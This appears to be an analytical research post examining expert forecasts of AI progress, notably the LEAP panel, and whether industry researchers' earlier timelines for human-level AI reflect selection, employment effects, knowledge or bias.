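A gap between industry and computer science as large as the average gap between experts and the public would be statistically significant only about two times in five, and a gap of the size estimated in 2019 about one time in seven. The panel could reliably detect a difference only if one group expected to wait about 75% longer than the other. The second wave had even less power. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals, which raises the detection threshold to 0.30.

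The published tests compare the groups on each forecast separately, so they show only that industry professionals do not expect dramatically faster progress. They don't show whether the differences all point the same way. If industry professionals expected slightly faster progress on 60 of the 68 forecasts, that pattern would be informative even if none of the individual differences were significant. To test whether industry professionals consistently expect faster progress, an analyst could average each person's standardised forecasts into one score, compare the two groups, and then shuffle the group labels thousands of times to see how often chance produces as large a gap.

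### Larger differences within groups

Members of the panel disagree widely with each other. These are forecasts from summer 2025.

| Question | Median expert | Lowest quarter of experts | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 10% or less | 40% or more |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, 2030 | 18% | 9% or less | 30% or more |
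| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| Probability that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | 30% or less | 81% or more |

Murphy and colleagues also asked people for a range as well as a central estimate, and combined the ranges into one distribution per question. Across questions, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

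Very little of that disagreement can come from the sector people work in. If industry professionals and computer scientists differed by a δ of 0.26, the largest difference that could easily have gone undetected, their averages would be about half a standard deviation apart. In two equal groups, that gap accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. The 2019 estimate would account for less than 1%. Knowing that a panelist works for a company therefore barely helps predict her forecast, even if companies and universities differ on average.

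In a separate 2026 survey, Ezra Karger, an economist who also works on LEAP, and his colleagues put the same questions to 401 members of the public, 38 superforecasters, 69 economists and 52 AI experts, of whom 27 specialised in industry and 25 in policy. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the AI experts thought rapid progress by 2030 somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did, and they expected a larger boost to economic growth. Karger's team reported the industry and policy specialists as one group, so the industry specialists may not share this optimism. Opinions also varied widely within every group.

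### General AI by 2050, if it comes before 2100

Heads of AI companies often predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's first survey included a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 to see whether experts agreed. In this scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, runs companies and does years of research in weeks. Experts gave it 23% on average, compared with 14% for superforecasters and 26% for the public. The middle half of experts gave it between 10% and 30%.

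The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world, so the 23% is better read as a predicted share of votes than as the chance of the scenario, which is how Murphy and colleagues present it. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", because people judge the same evidence differently. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the team for revising the report and the post after readers raised this problem. The 23% is also weak evidence of how many industry professionals agree with their chief executives.

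The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) more directly. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the probability at 80% and the median year, if it happens, at 2050. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

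The condition matters for comparisons with other surveys. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives a rough overall probability.

| By the end of | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, by interpolation. The conference authors surveyed in December 2024 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, about 15 years earlier. The AGI definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, but harder in that it requires better performance than nine in ten professionals. Waiting for a majority of a divided panel to agree probably delays the date too. Even so, 15 years is a large gap, given that the panel survey was held more than a year later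 and expectations were moving earlier in the meantime. The panel has many economists and policy researchers, who did not take part in the conference-author surveys, but the launch results give no clear sign that these groups expect slower progress than the others.

The Institute's summary of the eighth wave gives AGI dates only for all experts combined, so readers cannot tell from it whether industry professionals expected AGI sooner than the other groups did. Their forecasts could differ by several years. The team weights the four expert groups equally, so industry professionals account for only a quarter of the weight in the combined date.

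### What repeated and checkable forecasts add

The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can separate changes of opinion from changes in who answers. When the estimate from surveys of conference authors moves by five or ten years, part of the change may come from new respondents. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

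Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate forecasters also win prizes. Accuracy is measured with proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, her expected score rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A company employee who changes a forecast to sound confident, or an academic who changes one to sound sober, would lose money on average.

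Scores on questions about 2026 can also help show whose long-range forecasts deserve attention. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the expert groups' accuracy as questions resolve, and to test whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular long-term views. Accuracy over one or two years may not carry over to forecasts for 2050, but a one-off survey about HLMI cannot provide comparable evidence for decades.

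### Forecasts that have already met the facts

The panel's clearest miss so far is on programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming ability. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader's comment below the post notes that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The forecast was still clearly too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

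Progress also appears to be outpacing the forecasts on a question from spring 2026. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If it quadruples every year, which Murphy and colleagues consider the low end of the likely range for METR's measurements, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

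Similar errors appeared in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, for which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts' forecasts on AI were closer to the results. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests, as reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

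| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Experts also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A Google system did it in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, though the experts' was closer.

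None of this compares company with university experts. The nearest evidence is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored various forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. However, chief executives are not typical of company researchers, and Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. One LEAP panelist was harsher, calling the Anthropic chief executive's forecast that AI would soon do 90% of coding "a fantastic dud".

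People who expect human-level AI soon can also be good at short-range forecasts without working for a leading company. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were largely right. But they were not a random sample of the field, and a group that always predicts more progress than others will look accurate in a year of rapid progress, whether or not it knows anything they don't. The same caution would apply if LEAP's industry professionals had the best scores for 2026, so the comparison also needs questions on which progress was slower than expected.

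## Does selection into industry explain the gap?

Company researchers may expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than university researchers do because people who already expect it soon are more likely to take company jobs. This selection could easily produce a gap as large as the one in the 2019 survey, where academics expected to wait about 19% longer. But nobody has published forecasts from the same researchers before and after they joined a company, which would be needed to tell selection from an effect of the job itself. The 2019 estimate is also so imprecise that there may be no gap.

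### Four possible explanations

Rather than selection, the gap could arise because working at a company changes what people believe. Employees may see unreleased systems, gain financially if AI succeeds, or work with colleagues who expect rapid progress. Company and university researchers may also differ in where they studied, how senior they are and what they work on, which may be linked to their forecasts. The gap may also be due to chance.

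| Explanation | Before anyone takes a company job | After some people take one |
|---|---|---|
| Selection into industry | Future company researchers already give earlier dates | The gap stays the same |
| Effect of employment | Future company and university researchers agree | People who join companies move to earlier dates |
| Region, seniority or subfield | Future company researchers give earlier dates, but similar people who stay at universities do too | The gap stays the same and disappears when an analyst compares similar people |
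| Chance | No real difference | No real difference, and estimates from different surveys scatter around zero |

Several of these can be true at once, and their effects can cancel out.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the case for selection. The date a person predicts for human-level AI depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on other things, such as her general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and AI researchers who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. The evidence is a dataset of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In it, the median AGI researcher predicted a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The groups are small, with only 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000.

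AI Impacts concedes that expertise could also explain the difference, but argues that selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups, because it sees few reasons to expect other effects in the opposite direction. That assumption is doubtful for company jobs, since someone who sees every day how hard it is to make a system reliable enough to sell may become more cautious. If selection made academics' estimated wait for human-level AI 46% longer than company researchers', and company work then lengthened company researchers' estimates by 23%, the gap in a survey would be only 19%.

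### How large a gap selection alone can produce

Suppose the logarithms of researchers' estimates of the years until human-level AI follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the median estimate is 40 years. Suppose also that 40% of researchers with estimates below the median join companies, compared with 20% of those above it, and that nobody changes their estimate after taking a job.

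Companies then employ 30% of researchers, and two-thirds of their staff come from the half with shorter waits. Only three-sevenths of academics do. The average of each half of a bell curve lies 0.80 standard deviations from the centre, so the average logged wait, measured from the overall average, is

company researchers: 2/3 × (−0.80) + 1/3 × 0.80 = −0.27

academics: 3/7 × (−0.80) + 4/7 × 0.80 = 0.11.

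Academics' typical wait for human-level AI is 45 years, and company researchers' is 31. The difference between the logarithms of the waits is 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46, so academics expect to wait about 46% longer, although company researchers have no special knowledge and their jobs have had no effect on them.

This gap is more than twice the 2019 estimate, though inside its 95% interval, which extends to 69% longer. The logarithms of answers in the real surveys have a standard deviation of about 1.2. With that value, the same joining rates produce a gap of 58%. Much weaker selection is enough to match the 2019 estimate.

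| Join companies, shorter waits | Join companies, longer waits | Academics' extra wait | Academics' wait if company researchers expect 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 28% | 8% | 43 years |
| 35% | 25% | 21% | 48 years |
| 40% | 20% | 46% | 58 years |
| 45% | 15% | 77% | 71 years |

A mild tendency for believers in rapid progress to prefer companies is enough to produce the gap. If 35% of them joined companies, compared with 25% of other researchers, the gap would still be 21%, even though most people would be choosing jobs for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, such as pay or location.

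In the model, when companies employ 30% of researchers, their staff are further from the average for the whole field than academics are. But in the United States, most AI researchers no longer work at universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to Census Bureau employment records. The share working outside universities, which the paper calls industry, rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

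If 78% of the researchers who expect human-level AI sooner and 58% of the others worked for companies, the gap between company and university estimates would be about 44%. Company researchers would expect to wait 36 years and academics 51, compared with 40 for all researchers. A survey with 80% academics would then report a typical wait of about 48 years, eight years longer than the figure for all researchers.

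### Why one survey cannot separate selection from employment

The same 46% gap can arise in very different ways.

| Cause | Joining rates, shorter and longer waits | Effect of a company job on a person's wait | Academics' extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 40% and 20% | None | 46% |
| Employment only | 30% and 30% | 32% shorter | 46% |
| Both | 35% and 25% | 17% shorter | 46% |

A survey that asks each person once records only the final column. The spread of answers could in principle help, because selection makes company researchers' answers slightly more alike. Under selection alone, the standard deviation of their logged waits falls from 1 to 0.96. But with 66 people outside academia, as in the 2019 regression, a survey can measure this standard deviation only to within about 0.17.

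Working at a company might make researchers' views more alike, which would narrow their spread. If every company researcher moved a quarter of the way towards her colleagues' average view, the standard deviation would drop from 0.96 to 0.72, a change that might be detectable even with 66 people. The average would not move, so conformity alone cannot create a gap between sectors. Colleagues could create one only if newcomers adopted the views of established staff more than established staff adopted theirs.

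Statistical controls handle differences in region and seniority well, provided the survey measures them. For regional differences in forecast dates to produce the 2019 sector estimate on their own, the share of people who studied in Asia would have to be 36 percentage points higher in companies than in universities, and the regression already adjusts for region. Zhang and colleagues note that region of study can misclassify where up to 20% of people come from, but the remaining error is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

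Seniority is even less likely to explain the gap. Akcigit and colleagues found that the median AI researcher is 37 in industry and 42 in academia. But time in the field had no clear link with forecasts in 2016 or 2019.

Subfield is harder to dismiss because none of the published regressions includes it. Company researchers are more likely to specialise in deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. If the share of people working on such methods were 10 percentage points higher in companies than in universities, and those people expected to wait half as long as everyone else, academics' waits would be about 7% longer for that reason alone. Shares would have to differ by about 25 points to produce a 19% gap. Adjusting for subfield could also hide selection, since someone who thinks that larger systems will soon lead to HLMI may choose both a research topic and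 an employer for that reason.

The surveys did not record the most important control, what each person believed before taking the job. Current attitudes are a poor substitute because the job may have changed them.

The choice of comparison can matter a lot in research on scientists' pay. Among postdoctoral biologists with several job offers, jobs that allowed more science paid less. This result depends on comparing offers made to the same person, since abler scientists may get offers that are better in every respect. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* estimates that industrial scientists earn 28% more than academic ones, but only 13% more after accounting for personal characteristics and sector choice, so differences between the people explain more than half of the raw gap. There is no comparable estimate for forecasts.

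### The case that insiders know more

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research and thereby set off runaway progress. Seven worked at frontier companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left one, and nine were in academia. Academics were more sceptical of runaway progress than company staff were. Some company staff attributed this gap to academics being less well informed, and to people who believe deeply in the technology leaving universities to join the companies.

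The interviews cannot show which is right or how large the divide is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The divide is about explosive growth, so it may not extend to dates for HLMI.

Insiders have a head start on new systems. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other improvements before releasing GPT-4. The head start may grow, because 17 of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twelve mentioned the wish to preserve a competitive advantage, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power.

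If company researchers see new systems six months before outsiders and react to them as outsiders later do, the resulting gap between the two groups' dates is roughly the amount by which outsiders' dates will change in the next six months. The rate at which dates changed between the AI Impacts surveys gives an idea of its size.

| Period | Change in the 50% year | Time between surveys | Gap from a six-month head start |
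|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | 73 months | 1 month |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 15 months | 5 years |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | 14 months | 2 years |

Early access could therefore have produced a gap of several years in 2023 but almost none before 2022, so it is a poor explanation for the 2019 estimate. If company researchers in 2019 had known something important that soon became public, other people's estimates should have moved by 2022, and they hardly did. Early access also cannot explain much about company researchers who work at a bank or a chip maker and see no unreleased systems. Other kinds of knowledge, such as experience of how quickly systems improve with more computing power, might produce a longer-lasting gap.

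### The case that their interests bias them

Sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues said that laboratories benefit from overpromising. A start-up founder, discussing whether companies would release their best systems, said that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. AI Impacts lists wishful thinking and self-serving bias among the possible reasons why experts' forecasts are too early.

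According to Akcigit and colleagues, the income needed to be among the top 1% of earners in industry AI research rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

These incentives affect public statements more directly than survey answers. A company researcher gains nothing by exaggerating in a confidential questionnaire that reports only group results, so her interests would affect her answers only if they changed what she sincerely believes. For example, she may like to think that her shares will be valuable and her work historic. The 2019 survey found no clear link between optimism and estimated arrival dates, which counts against this sort of wishful thinking.

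University researchers have interests too, since their work would matter less if HLMI were close and depended on computing power that only companies can afford. This gives them a reason to hope that it is far away. A gap between the two sectors' estimates does not show which sector is biased.

Former employees could help separate the effects of knowledge and financial interests, because they keep much of what they learned and no longer draw a salary, although some still own shares. If they gave the same dates as current staff, salaries would be a less likely cause of the gap. The interviews included only four former employees, too few for that comparison. It would also help to compare the accuracy of short-range forecasts by sector, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may eventually publish.

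### Why researchers choose companies

Scientists sort themselves between universities and companies by their preferences. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 PhD students in science and engineering. Students who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to practical application.

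The preferences that lead researchers into industry cause a forecast gap only if they are linked to forecasts. A wish for better pay has no obvious link to them. A wish for more resources plausibly does, since a person who thinks that HLMI mainly requires more computing power has a good reason to join a company that has it. But a student who wants to build useful products may have little interest in HLMI and think it remote, which would make the company group's forecast dates later.

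AI researchers now have strong reasons to join companies whatever they believe about HLMI. MIT Sloan describes a 2023 paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson on industry's growing lead in basic AI research, and quotes Thompson's worry that academics are getting priced out. The three researchers found that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. With so many making the same choice, belief in rapid progress can't be what sets most of them apart.

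*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. Age and citations had no clear link with forecast dates in the 2016 and 2019 surveys, so this pattern alone would not create a gap. But the academics who move are not a random sample, which makes it more plausible that they also differ in unmeasured beliefs.

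Akcigit and colleagues found that after moving permanently to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish any. Surveys of conference authors therefore miss many of them.

Selection can begin well before the first company job. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a later project in which Roach and Sauermann surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities at the start of their studies and again three years later. About 80% were at first interested in an academic career, and a third of these had lost that interest entirely by the time they neared graduation.

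Because preferences change this much, it is hard to separate selection from the effect of employment. A student might spend a summer at a company, come to expect HLMI sooner and then take a permanent job there. If she were first surveyed just before graduation, this would look like selection. Adding a question about HLMI and a third wave a few years after graduation to the same two-wave design would show whether future company researchers differed from the start.

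### The 49 people who answered twice

The 2019 survey comes closest to a test. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and received 84 replies. For 49 people, they could compare HLMI forecasts with those the same people had given three years earlier to the same question in the same framing. The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, so its expected wait rose from 46 years to 57. Two tests of the change gave p-values of about 0.10 and 0.11, so it was not statistically significant.

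The change also depends on how the question was framed.

| Group and answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 people asked for years: median wait for a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
| 22 people asked for probabilities: median chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| The same 22 people: median chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| The same 22 people: median chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

People who gave years moved their median date slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059, but a test found no clear change (p = 0.86). People who gave probabilities became more doubtful (p = 0.03). The 14-year delay in the combined forecast seems to come mainly from the 22 people who gave probabilities, and it may reflect how people handle small probabilities more than a change of mind.

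The published tables give panel members' gender, citations, PhD start year and where they took their first degree, but not their employers or job changes. The tables therefore cannot show whether people who joined companies moved their forecasts to earlier dates than people who stayed at universities did. The 2016 questionnaire asked where people worked, so the team may be able to identify those who changed sector if it can establish where they worked in 2019.

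Even so, the panel would be too small. If a tenth of the 49 had moved from a university to a company, there would be about five movers and 44 others. If three-year changes in the log of people's predicted waits had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/44) = 0.47. A company job would then have to shorten predicted waits by about 73% to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

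A study would need at least 200 movers, even with an unlimited number of stayers, to detect an effect of 0.2, which is equivalent to the stayers' waits growing 22% longer relative to the movers'. AI Impacts has the largest list of earlier respondents, with 1,714 HLMI forecasts from 2023. If it wrote to all of them again and 24% replied, as in 2019, it would have about 410 pairs of forecasts and perhaps 40 movers. With that sample, it could detect a job effect only if the effect cut waits by more than a third.

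Any such test also needs to track researchers who stay at universities, because opinion across the whole field can shift quickly, as it did between 2022 and 2023. Only the difference between how much their estimates change and how much the estimates of those who move to companies change would measure the effect of working in industry.

### Staff of the leading laboratories

Selection is likely to be strongest at the few companies that set out to build human-level AI, because their staff choose an employer with that stated goal and the employer also chooses them. Suppose these laboratories employ 2% of all researchers, and 5% of the quarter of researchers who expect HLMI soonest join them, compared with 1% of everyone else. With the same bell curve as before, laboratory staff would typically expect HLMI in about 21 years, compared with 40 for the typical researcher, even if nothing they saw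 inside the laboratory had changed their estimates.

Even this difference would barely show in a sector comparison, because these laboratories employ only a small part of the company group. The typical move to industry is to a different kind of firm. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the rise in moves out of academia to young researchers joining firms that are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees, criteria that exclude OpenAI and Anthropic.

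Early dates from laboratory staff are therefore weak evidence that they know something others don't, but we shouldn't dismiss those dates just because believers are more likely to apply. The laboratories could collect better evidence by asking every applicant, before deciding whom to hire, for the year by which they think human-level AI is 50% likely to arrive, then asking both the successful and unsuccessful applicants again a year later. The first answers would show how far applicants differ from other researchers. Because both groups wanted the job, any later divergence between them would be a better measure of how working at a laboratory changes a forecast. The comparison would still be imperfect if the laboratories preferred applicants whose views were already changing.
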